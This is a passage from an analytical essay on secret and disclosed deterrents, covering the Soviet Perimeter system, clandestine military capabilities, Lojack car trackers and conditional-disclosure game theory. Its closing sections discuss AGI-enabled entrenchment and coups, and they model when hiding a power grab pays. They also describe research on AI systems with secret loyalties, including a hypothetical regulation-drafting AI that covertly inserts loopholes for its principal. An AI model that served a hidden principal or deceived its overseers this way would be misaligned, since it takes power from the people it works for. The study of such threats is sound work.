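It is hard to say how much protection the Soviet Union gave up by keeping Perimeter secret, because the Americans never attacked. They knew it had thousands of warheads, so they already had good reason to expect retaliation for an ordinary attack. Perimeter addressed a narrower fear that, according to Hoffman, Soviet leaders had from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards: American missiles could kill them within minutes. Control of the weapons was highly centralised, so an American planner might have hoped that a strike on Moscow would paralyse the whole arsenal. Perimeter made that much less likely, but a planner who did not know about the system would still have hoped for it.

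### Why Moscow said nothing

Thompson asked his sources why the Soviet Union had not told the United States about Perimeter. He gave three reasons, in a passage that The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reprinted. The Soviets were extremely secretive, they feared that the Americans would disable the system if they knew about it, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. He found the last reason the most interesting.

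Hoffman found that Russians were still guarded about nuclear command even after the Soviet collapse. Yarynich published his book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*, in 2003 with Blair's organisation in the United States rather than in Moscow. According to ABC News, he worried in 2009 that his openness was putting him at risk. Thompson had heard of a Russian official who talked to Americans about Perimeter and then died after a mysterious fall down a flight of stairs.

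Habit can explain why nobody got round to announcing Perimeter, especially if an announcement would have needed the approval of several cautious officials. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because the Soviet government publicised its nuclear policy when that suited it, as in 1982, when it announced that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. In 1985 Belyakov proposed in an official paper that the adversary be notified, so the idea was not unthinkable.

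The fear that the United States would disable the system has a sound technical basis, because Perimeter replaced a large command network with a few radio stations, antennas and rockets. If the Americans had known where these were, they could have targeted them in the first minutes of a war, and if they had known the frequencies, they might have tried to jam the signals.

This is a good reason for hiding the bunkers and the codes, but the Soviet Union could have announced that retaliation would follow the death of its leaders without saying how the orders would travel. Even that announcement would have carried some risk, because American analysts would have gone back to their records of past tests and might have seen the significance of two launches forty minutes apart.

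Russia's conduct after the disclosure also counts against this explanation. Blair's article gave the approximate position of the radio bunker, named the types of rocket and described the antenna. Russia kept the system anyway, so it evidently did not think that publicity had made it useless. It may have reduced the danger by putting the rockets on mobile launchers, which are harder to hit than silos. Blair had mentioned mobile SS-25 launchers in 1993, and according to Podvig's contributors, a newer version called Perimeter-RTs used modified SS-25 missiles in place of the earlier SS-17s and SS-20s.

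### A system to restrain its owners

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, both sources for Thompson, claimed that Perimeter was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. Suppose the early-warning system reports American missiles on the way. Smith cites Thompson's estimate that an attack from submarines would leave the leadership barely thirteen minutes. A leader who launches at once will have started a nuclear war by mistake if the warning is false. But if it is true and he waits, he may die before he can give the order, and the Soviet Union may never retaliate.

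Perimeter makes it less risky for a leader to wait after a warning of attack, because he can switch the system on first. If the warning was false, no explosions follow and he switches it off. If it was true, others will retaliate without him. He therefore no longer has to choose between retaliating on doubtful information and not retaliating at all.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the leader thinks leaving a real attack unanswered would be as bad as starting a war over a false alarm, and that an immediate launch is certain to work. If waiting leaves only a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, he should launch once he is about 53 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 per cent, he should wait until he is about 91 per cent sure.

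On this account, the secrecy is much less puzzling, because Perimeter was meant to change the behaviour of Soviet leaders, who knew about it. Its effect on them didn't depend on whether the Americans knew. Like Ulysses's ropes, Perimeter was meant to restrain the side that set it up, but Soviet leaders could still launch early and just had less reason to.

The rejected plan for an automatic Perimeter fits this purpose, because a leader could have started the countdown on a first warning and stopped it if the alarm was false. The rest of the command system also had checks on hasty decisions. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order the central command post to generate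 the signal by hand, so he could not start a war alone.

The same chapter also contains contrary evidence. In the 1970s, when designers conceived Perimeter, the Soviet Union began a large programme to make it possible to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed. This became the main option in its doctrine. If the government had mainly wanted to keep its leaders from launching early, it would have had less reason to invest so heavily in helping them do it. Perhaps it wanted whoever was in charge to be able to choose between launching on warning and waiting.

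The source of the claim is another reason for caution. Yarynich had firsthand knowledge, but he was speaking decades later, after he had developed grave doubts about the weapons he had spent his career on. He would naturally stress the peaceful side of what he had built. Thompson published no document from the 1970s or 1980s that describes restraint as Perimeter's purpose. Perimeter could also have restrained the leaders only if they trusted it to work, and the declassified interviews suggest that not all of them did.

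Even if restraint was the main aim, it does not explain the secrecy on its own. Telling the Americans about Perimeter would not have made a Soviet leader more eager to launch. It could have made him calmer, since an enemy who knew that killing him would not prevent retaliation had less reason to try. An announcement could therefore have added deterrence without weakening restraint. Restraint explains why Perimeter was worth building even in secret, but habit and the fear of countermeasures are still needed to explain why the Soviet Union did not announce it.

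### The American arrangement

Habit also looks less like a peculiarly Soviet failing because, as Blair reported, the United States had its own version of the doomsday machine, which relied more on people and less on machinery. American commanders had the authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's equipment checks for almost the same conditions.

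Specialists call this predelegation because the leaders hand over their authority in advance. According to Blair, the United States had such arrangements, in several variants, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. In 1993 he presumed they were still in force and urged the president to revoke them.

The American public knew little about this. Blair described a widespread belief that neither country's armed forces could physically launch a nuclear attack without codes from their president. In fact both militaries held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack. An American government that announced predelegation would have had to admit this and explain to voters why officers they had not elected could start a nuclear exchange. Washington kept predelegation secret, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret even though it had no voters to worry about.

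Secret predelegation has the same flaw as a deterrent that a secret Perimeter has, and it commits a country less firmly to retaliation. A commander with predelegated authority still has to decide to retaliate while his own country is under attack. Perimeter, even in Podvig's account, bypasses the thousands of people between the command bunker and the silos, any of whom might have hesitated.

Perimeter also left more physical evidence than an order delegating authority would. The Soviet Union had to dig bunkers, modify missiles and test them in flight, all within sight of American satellites. Such an order may exist only as a document in a safe and in the memories of the officers who received it. Even so, the hardware did not expose Perimeter. The Americans had watched the 1984 test, but the published explanation of what it meant came from people who had worked on the system and decided to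 talk.

### From secret to taunt

The day after Blair's article appeared, Britain's Independent reported that, if Blair was right, Boris Yeltsin had inherited a doomsday machine. Articles by other specialists followed. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* described Perimeter as having been an open secret since 1993.

Some of the people who most needed to know about Perimeter seem not to have heard of it. Thompson found that George Shultz, who was secretary of state during the 1984 test, did not know of the system. Neither did James Woolsey, who was director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared in a major American newspaper. When Thompson described the system to him, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

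He may have known about Perimeter and been discreet. Thompson found American officials as reluctant as Russian ones to discuss it, and some American officials had confirmed details to Blair. But if his surprise was genuine, it shows how little a leak can do for deterrence. An outside expert's article that the government concerned neither confirms nor explains is a poor way to communicate a threat.

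Official confirmation came only in 2011, when, according to The Blaze's *Unintended consequences*, General Sergey Karakayev of the Russian Strategic Rocket Forces told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system was "on combat duty". This was 18 years after Blair's article and 26 years after Perimeter entered service.

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, used Perimeter as a threat. President Trump had given Russia ten days to end its war against Ukraine, and Medvedev criticised the ultimatum. Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025) recounts that Trump called him a "failed former President" and warned him to watch his words.

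On 31 July Medvedev answered on Telegram, threatening the United States with the Dead Hand and joking in the same sentence about whether it existed. He advised Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. He called it "fabled" in the translation that The Moscow Times (2025) used, while The Blaze translated the phrase as "non-existent in nature".

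Trump replied the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) quotes him saying this was in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory statements are more than just that". He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power.

Medvedev's remark was a weak threat by Schelling's standards. He did not command the system, committed nobody to using it, and gave Trump no reason to think a Russian response had become more likely. The Kremlin weakened the threat further on 4 August, when its spokesman urged everyone to be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric and said that Putin decided Russian foreign policy.

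The Finnish researcher Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, judged Trump's surprisingly strong response useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion, although it was unclear what the submarine order involved. If he is right, a public reference to Perimeter led to a firmer American posture and won Russia no visible concession. In 1985, Belyakov had instead proposed that the government that owned the system formally tell its adversary what would happen if the adversary attacked.

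## Deterrents that lose their force when revealed

Perimeter stayed in service after Blair's article, despite Soviet fears that the Americans would disable it. Other secret military capabilities would stop working if they were publicized in this way. Suppose a navy can follow its enemy's missile submarines by listening for them. The enemy has no reason to act more cautiously if the navy says nothing, but if the navy explains how it finds the submarines, the enemy will build quieter ones and the navy will lose track of them.

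*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls this kind of secret a clandestine capability. Unlike a new tank, it may not work at all once the enemy learns about it. One example in the paper is an alleged American effort to use cyber and electronic warfare to neutralise North Korean missiles before launch. If the North Koreans knew which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting, they could fix them.

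The owner could claim that it can find the adversary's submarines but refuse to say how. Anyone can claim that, though, and Green and Long expect the adversary to react like the American general in *Dr. Strangelove* who dismisses the doomsday machine as "an obvious commie trick". A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also give the adversary's engineers something to study. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said that his department would reveal some capabilities for deterrence and conceal others for an advantage in war, which leaves open how to decide which ones to reveal.

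### When it pays to reveal

Green and Long recommend that policymakers ask how easily the owner could replace the capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. A capability that is irreplaceable and easy to counter should stay secret. The owner can reveal a replaceable capability if the adversary is likely to respond slowly or badly.

An invented example shows why both questions matter. Suppose the owner's loss from a war would be 100, or 40 if its secret capability worked, and the chance of war is 10 per cent. If the owner keeps the secret, its expected loss is 4. If it reveals the capability and the adversary finds no countermeasure, the chance of war falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 2. If the adversary does find one, the chance of war returns to 10 per cent, the capability is useless, and the expected loss is 10. Revealing is worthwhile only if the chance of a countermeasure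 is below one in four. But if the owner has a substitute in reserve that would reduce the loss from war to 60, revealing is worthwhile whenever that chance is below one in two.

The ability to track Soviet submarines was the kind of capability that should stay secret. The United States was very good at it in the 1960s and told nobody, for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviets made their boats quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost. This is the most instructive of Green and Long's cases because the secret came out against the United States' wishes, which tested its prediction of how the Soviets would respond.

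American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles could not make the Soviets more cautious while it stayed secret. In an earlier paper, Long and Green argued that this intelligence had left second-strike forces, the weapons a state keeps for retaliation, far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. If they were right, the Soviets may have relied on submarines that the Americans could have sunk at the start of a war.

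An adversary can also respond by changing how it operates. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet submarines at first had to sail fairly close to American shores because their missiles had a short range. As missile range grew and the West got better at hunting submarines, they stayed in "bastions" near home, where Soviet aircraft, missiles and surface ships could protect them.

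CANOPY WING, if it existed, was an even clearer case for secrecy. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including that of the strategic nuclear forces. Green and Long think the Americans did not reveal it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Announcing it might also have been dangerous, since leaders who expect to lose contact with their missiles have a reason to launch them early. But the evidence for the programme is thin, so we cannot learn much from it about how governments choose.

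The American government made the opposite choice after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications, revealing that it could listen to them. Green and Long suggest two reasons why the risk was acceptable. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets. The Soviet Air Defence Forces were also sclerotic and politically powerful, so they were likely to resist a major overhaul. In return, the administration could prove that Moscow was lying about how the airliner had been lost. The case therefore shows when a government can reveal a capability without losing much, but it provides little evidence about deterrence.

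### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Deception may let an owner avoid the choice for a time. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked but seems to have misled them about how they worked. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which revealed most of what the KGB was collecting on Western technology, so the Americans knew what Soviet spies were looking for. A chief architect of the CIA's deception campaign later wrote, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon had fed the Soviets misleading information about space defence, stealth aircraft and other aircraft.

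A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for countering stealth. It also found that what they had learned had helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research, so even partial disclosure had a downside. Green and Long claim only that the disclosure may have strengthened deterrence. The lack of a countermeasure is weak evidence that the deception worked, because stealth might have been just as hard to counter if the Soviets had understood it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also uses two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, as case studies in the deliberate, partial disclosure of capabilities.

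Holmes thinks the method can be applied widely. He points out that the Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to do something, whereas Green and Long often use the word for the equipment. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships precisely from several hundred miles away and still keep secret the technical data on the missile, its sensors and its fire control.

Appearances can mislead, however. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noted in the 1970s that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships with far better technology looked unimpressive because they kept their missiles inside the hull. An owner that shows only effects may therefore look weaker than a less capable rival that displays its weapons better.

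Most earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to signal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this claim needs qualifying for long peacetime rivalries, and that states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it and when it is unclear whether the adversary could counter it. Holmes explains that secrecy is most valuable in a crisis, when fighting may be near, while in a long competition a display of strength can win allies and discourage rivals. But Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, find that revealing a capability can be useful in a crisis too. A state may do so instead of taking direct military action, to lower the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

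David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the 2020 article in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long on the risks of technological diffusion. Diffusion complicates the two questions because an adversary that cannot counter a capability may still be able to copy it, as may states that the owner never meant to impress. Hiding the method makes copying harder but does not prevent it, since rivals who know that a capability is possible also know that it is worth funding.

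Secrecy also causes problems for a weapon's owner. The American government protects its most sensitive projects through special access programmes, which only a limited number of people may know about. Even in classified war games, many players know nothing about the capabilities and have to trust that they will work. One wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may work badly or not at all.

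### What the adversary has to know

To be deterred, an adversary must know that a response exists and roughly what would trigger it, because nobody can deliberately avoid an act without knowing that it is forbidden. But the owner can weaken the deterrent by disclosing exactly what triggers the response or how it works. An attacker who knows that retaliation follows the tenth explosion may try to win with nine, and one who knows which sensors count the explosions may try to blind them.

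A deterrent's owner can usually keep its workings secret, as the Soviet Union could have done with Perimeter's bunkers. This is harder with submarine tracking, because a country that learns its submarines are being followed will start looking for how it is done.

Britain's letters of last resort are an unusually clear case of a deterrent that is partly public and partly secret. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in safes on board and are destroyed unread when the prime minister leaves office. Everybody can know that the letters exist and roughly when a commander would open one, but only the prime minister knows whether they order retaliation.

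If the prime minister's letter orders retaliation, it is a self-enforcing commitment, but an attacker has to guess what it orders. The attacker in the earlier example would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. If it thinks there is a one in three chance that the letter orders retaliation and the crew obeys, its expected loss is about 33, which exceeds the gain, so it does not attack. Because the attacker cannot see the letter, a prime minister who has secretly ordered restraint gets the same protection as one who has secretly ordered retaliation.

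The letter's secrecy serves a different purpose from CANOPY WING's. An enemy who read an order to retaliate could not use it to disable the submarine, but an enemy who read an order not to retaliate would have much less to fear. Sealing the letter lets a prime minister keep the deterrent without deciding to retaliate, though it leaves an attacker less certain of retaliation than a published order to retaliate would.

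### Hidden trackers in cars

Car theft provides better data than nuclear war on whether people can be deterred by something they cannot see. Lojack is a radio transmitter, about the size of a deck of cards, that installers hide in one of many places in a car. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal.

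Thieves cannot tell which cars have Lojack, so buying it does not make a particular car less likely to be stolen. Any fall in theft comes from thieves knowing that some cars in the area have it, or from the police catching more thieves. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) tried to measure this fall by comparing theft in American markets with and without Lojack. They could do this because Lojack entered markets at different times, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and South Florida in 1988 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. They also had to account for the effect of theft on Lojack purchases, because people buy more security equipment where theft is high, as the column *Property Is Theft* explains.

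Ayres and Levitt found that every three Lojack devices installed in central cities prevented about one car theft a year, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary. After Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, though these simple before-and-after comparisons may also reflect other causes. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of an additional device was about fifteen times its social cost, but the buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit.

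These effects are surprisingly large given how few cars had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, puts the share in Ayres and Levitt's study at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. His model of the thief resembles the attacker's calculation. The thief steals a car if

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C,

where B is what a buyer will pay for the car, P the chance of getting caught, J the cost of going to jail, and C the cost of stealing the car. If nobody can tell which cars have trackers, P goes up a little for all of them.

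A small increase in P matters much more to professionals, because they steal many cars. If 2 per cent of cars have trackers, someone who steals 100 cars has about an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one with a tracker. The risk is worse for a chop shop, where criminals break up stolen cars for parts, because one tracked car can lead the police to the whole business. *Freakonomics of car theft* (Ayres 2007) also stresses the effect on professional thieves.

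Some of the reduction in thefts may have come from jailing thieves rather than frightening them. The arrest rate for thefts of cars with Lojack was three times the rate for other cars, and the device led the police to 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone. That part of the reduction would have happened even if no thief had ever heard of Lojack.

In Mexico, by contrast, thieves could tell which cars were risky to steal. Ford installed Lojack in certain new models sold in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare the risk before and after the programme began, allowing for local trends and differences between models. The risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. However, thieves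 took about 22 more cars of the same models in states without Lojack, so 18 per cent of the thefts avoided had only moved to other states. He found no clear increase in thefts of other models.

In Mexico the device itself stayed hidden, and knowing that a model might have one was enough to deter thieves. In the 2008 version of his study, Gonzalez-Navarro reported that all of the new cars had the device but only 40 per cent of the three-year-old ones did, yet the effect on theft stayed roughly constant.

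The two countries together show what an owner gains by hiding where each deterrent is. If thieves know which cars have trackers, they can steal others, but if they know only that some cars have them, every car gets some protection. A car owner has little reason to pay to protect the neighbours' cars, whereas a government that owns a fleet of submarines gets all the benefit. It can announce that one submarine is always at sea while keeping its location secret.

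Thieves also learn about trackers from arrests. An adversary can't learn about a weapon from its use if nobody has used it, so a government relying on such a weapon has to make the adversary believe in it some other way.

### Disclosure with conditions

Proving strength can be dangerous when the evidence also reveals a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study this problem with a model of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess the army would learn which.

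Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 1 offers 0.6, both types accept and Country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak opponent accepts and Country 1 keeps 0.8, but a strong one fights and Country 1 can expect only 0.2. When Country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that its opponent is strong, the low offer averages 0.65, so Country 1 makes that offer and sometimes gets a war, which destroys 0.2 that the two countries could have shared.

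A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength by letting in Country 1's inspectors, but they would also find its weak point. Suppose Country 2 would lose 0.3 from a surprise attack there. Country 1 would gain 0.1 from attacking the right place and lose 0.2 from attacking the wrong one, so it will not attack on a guess, but it will attack once its inspectors have found the weak point. Country 2 would therefore lose more by letting them in than it could gain from avoiding the war, so it keeps them out.

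In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each country hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other country's device. Country 2's device discloses the information only if Country 1's device will offer a suitable division and not exploit the weak point. If Country 1 submits any other device, Country 2's device withholds the information and takes whatever action punishes Country 1 most.

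DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it as hard as possible. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Forges (2013) also required that no player could gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because players in their model can verify what others disclose.

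The proof assumes that players can bind themselves, recognise each other's devices, and coordinate through a random signal that they all trust. Recognition is a problem because a device that cooperates only with an exact counterpart would refuse to cooperate with a different device that behaved identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe programs that simulate one another and respond to the behaviour they observe. To stop the simulations from running endlessly, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε, which makes it slightly exploitable. If ε is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

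A program that lets others read its code may also expose secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the agreed information. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. They acknowledge that the model requires more transparency and ability to commit than human institutions or current AI systems have.

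The model is particularly difficult to apply to clandestine capabilities. The owner of a submarine-tracking method would need its adversary to make a promise it could not later break, not to build quieter boats. But engineers who have learned that their boats are too loud cannot forget it, and a government cannot easily prevent its successors from making them quieter. The model fits better where the danger comes from a single act that a machine could rule out, such as the surprise attack on the weak point.

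Even if such devices became practical, they might not help an outside observer. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a player can disclose its information to one player and withhold it from another. Two governments could therefore prove to each other that their deterrents worked without revealing anything about them to their own citizens or any other state.

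## How entrenchment works without being known

Even a half-hidden deterrent depends on what other people believe. Thieves have to know that some cars carry trackers, and an enemy has to know that a missile submarine is at sea. An entrenching commitment instead changes what later people can do. In the religious order described earlier, if the founder's AI systems refuse to fund an abbot, he goes without the money even if he has never heard of them and thinks the bank made a mistake.

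Opponents' beliefs matter to the founder only because opponents may take the money back if they find out about the commitment while they still can.

### Who has to know?

*AGI and Lock-in* breaks lasting entrenchment into three steps: preserving a specification of the values, carrying it out faithfully, and preventing disruption. The steps differ in how many people have to know about them.

Founders in the past could preserve their values only by teaching them or writing them down. Writing outlasts its writers, so we cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With artificial general intelligence, a founder could store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founder. Later systems could start up the stored mind whenever a new dilemma arose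 and ask it for a judgment.

Digital copies need not decay, because a computer can compare them and keep the majority version. If three copies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of an error in the same place, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001 per cent. Keeping the copies in different places protects them against fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all. This works even if no outsider knows that the copies exist. The founder has a reason to hide them, because anyone who wanted to destroy them would first have to find them.

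The second step takes workers, who until now have been people and have had to be told what to do and persuaded to keep doing it. A regime that depends on them can fall when they change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Caplan also thinks leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer.

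AI systems could do the same work without ageing. Their owner could test them in simulated crises, reset them regularly to an earlier state, and have several of them make an important decision separately. Hardly anyone except the founder and a central interpreter, such as the stored mind, would need to know the founder's values. Most of the AI systems would only need to want to follow the interpreter's instructions and to ask when they were unsure.

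Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain of this step than of the other two. Nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and the goals of even a well-made system might change as it learns. They think an entrencher faces a relatively easy version of the problem, partly because an institution that already dominates the world could ban rival AI and take its time testing its own.

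Somebody working in secret would have to keep up with competitors, and could hardly run a huge testing programme without someone asking what it was for. Secrecy therefore makes faithful execution harder, even though the execution does not depend on outsiders knowing about it.

Preventing disruption is the hardest step to hide. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. That institution would need to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or founding a civilisation in space beyond its reach. The institution could use AI to watch for such attempts. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. If computing kept getting cheaper, the institution could eventually afford an AI watcher for every person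 on Earth.

People would surely notice an institution like that. But the entrenchment would work even if they did not know what values the institution was protecting, or that nobody could change those values any more. The institution would be equally safe if they did know. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if the AI systems it relied on were truly loyal, critics could not threaten it, so it would have little or no reason to censor them.

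An entrencher who lacks such power has to get it. A large majority of the world's powers could agree to create an institution with that power, but they would all have to know what they were agreeing to. The entrencher could instead secretly take control of an institution that is already powerful, and would need to keep this secret only while others could still stop it.

### What secrecy is worth

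Let V be what the entrencher gains if the project succeeds, L what it loses if opponents stop the project, and d the chance that they learn of it in time and stop it. The expected value of trying is then

(1 − d)V − dL.

As an illustration, suppose V is 100 and L is 50. If the entrencher announces the project and d is 0.6, trying is worth 10. If it hides the project and d is 0.1, trying is worth 85. This entrencher does far better by keeping the project secret, whereas a defender who secretly commits to retaliation may be worse off than one who makes no commitment.

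In general, hiding is worth the reduction in d times the sum of V and L, which here is 0.5 × 150, or 75. Harsher punishment raises L, so it makes secrecy more valuable.

| Loss if stopped (L) | Value if announced (d = 0.6) | Value if hidden (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 85 |
| 100 | −20 | 80 |
| 200 | −80 | 70 |

Doubling the penalty deters an entrencher who would have acted openly but barely affects one who can hide. If d stays at 0.1, L has to exceed 900 before the hidden attempt stops being worthwhile. If inspectors could raise d to 0.5, an L of just over 100 would be enough. Opponents of hidden entrenchment therefore usually gain more from better detection than from heavier penalties.

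The formula leaves out some disadvantages of secrecy. A hidden project cannot recruit openly or appeal for public support, so it may achieve less. In the example with L at 50, however, secrecy would have to reduce the prize from 100 to about 17 before the entrencher did as well by announcing. Opponents might also punish a concealed attempt more severely than an open one. And an entrencher with a popular cause, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation, may face so little opposition that it gains nothing by hiding.

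### The point of no return

Opponents can stop a project only if they discover it before the point of no return, after which they can no longer undo it. Until then, secrecy protects the project. Suppose a hidden project has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each year, and that discovery means failure. If it needs five years to reach the point of no return, the chance of discovery before then, d, is about 0.1. If it needs twenty years, d is about 0.33, and the value of trying falls from 85 to about 50. Anything that slows the project therefore helps its opponents, even if they don't know the project exists.

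After the point of no return, d is zero whether or not anybody knows it. Secrecy then adds little and may even be a nuisance, because people who do not know they have lost may go on organising strikes or revolts that cannot succeed but take effort to put down. The entrencher can avoid these by disclosing what it has done, but then it has to convince people that resistance is hopeless. This is the same problem the maker of a deterrent has, since the arrangement worked best while hidden but is now more useful if everyone believes in it.

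People who seize power by force usually announce it. In the 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another and would rather end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the coup. For example, they capture a radio station and declare victory, or they gather the top generals and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects.

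These announcements come slightly before the point of no return and help bring it about, because the coup is not secure until enough soldiers think it is. The plotters would not need to persuade machines that would obey them anyway, and they would not need to control every machine. Davidson suggests that it would be enough if 10 per cent of the systems were secretly loyal and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

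An entrencher may not know exactly when its control has become irreversible, especially if that control has grown gradually. Disclosing too early would also hurt it more than disclosing too late. Suppose that it would lose 75 by disclosing early, as in the example above, and 5 from futile challenges if it stayed silent needlessly. It should then keep quiet until it is about 94 per cent sure that nobody can undo the project. Opponents who wait for an announcement will probably hear it too late to act.

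### Secret loyalties

AI systems that secretly serve somebody are a clear modern example of hidden entrenchment. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the actor that such a system serves its "principal". The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company, or anyone else with enough power. The definition in their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, requires that somebody caused the loyalty intentionally.

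This condition affects how to classify the best-known case. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and arose from information the model had about its own origins. If that is correct, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in this sense, though the case shows what one might look like in a model that the public uses. Investigators would also find such cases difficult to judge, because someone who had planted a loyalty could claim that it arose by accident.

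Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how often they are active and how much the model decides for itself. With the narrowest kind, the model takes one prearranged action when it meets one particular signal. With the broadest, it looks for opportunities to help its principal in every interaction and decides how best to use them. The broad kind is much better suited to entrenchment, for the same reason that the founder would rather store a mind than a set of rules. Nobody can list in advance every situation that will arise over the next fifty years, so a loyalty meant to last that long needs judgment.

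Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to draft its regulations, and the system is secretly loyal to the head of a large company. The system does competent work for the minister, but when a regulation would hurt the company, it writes in a loophole that she does not notice. She loses some of her power to regulate, and this would happen even if she had never thought about AI. If she knew about the loyalty, she could replace the system, so secrecy helps the loyalty last.

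The arrangement is self-enforcing because the system acts for its principal without waiting for further orders. The founder's arrangement entrenches a creed, but this one entrenches loyalty to a living person, who can still change his mind while everyone else is bound. It could become more permanent if he gained enough power and then set up AI systems to pursue his goals after his death.

### From one generation of systems to the next

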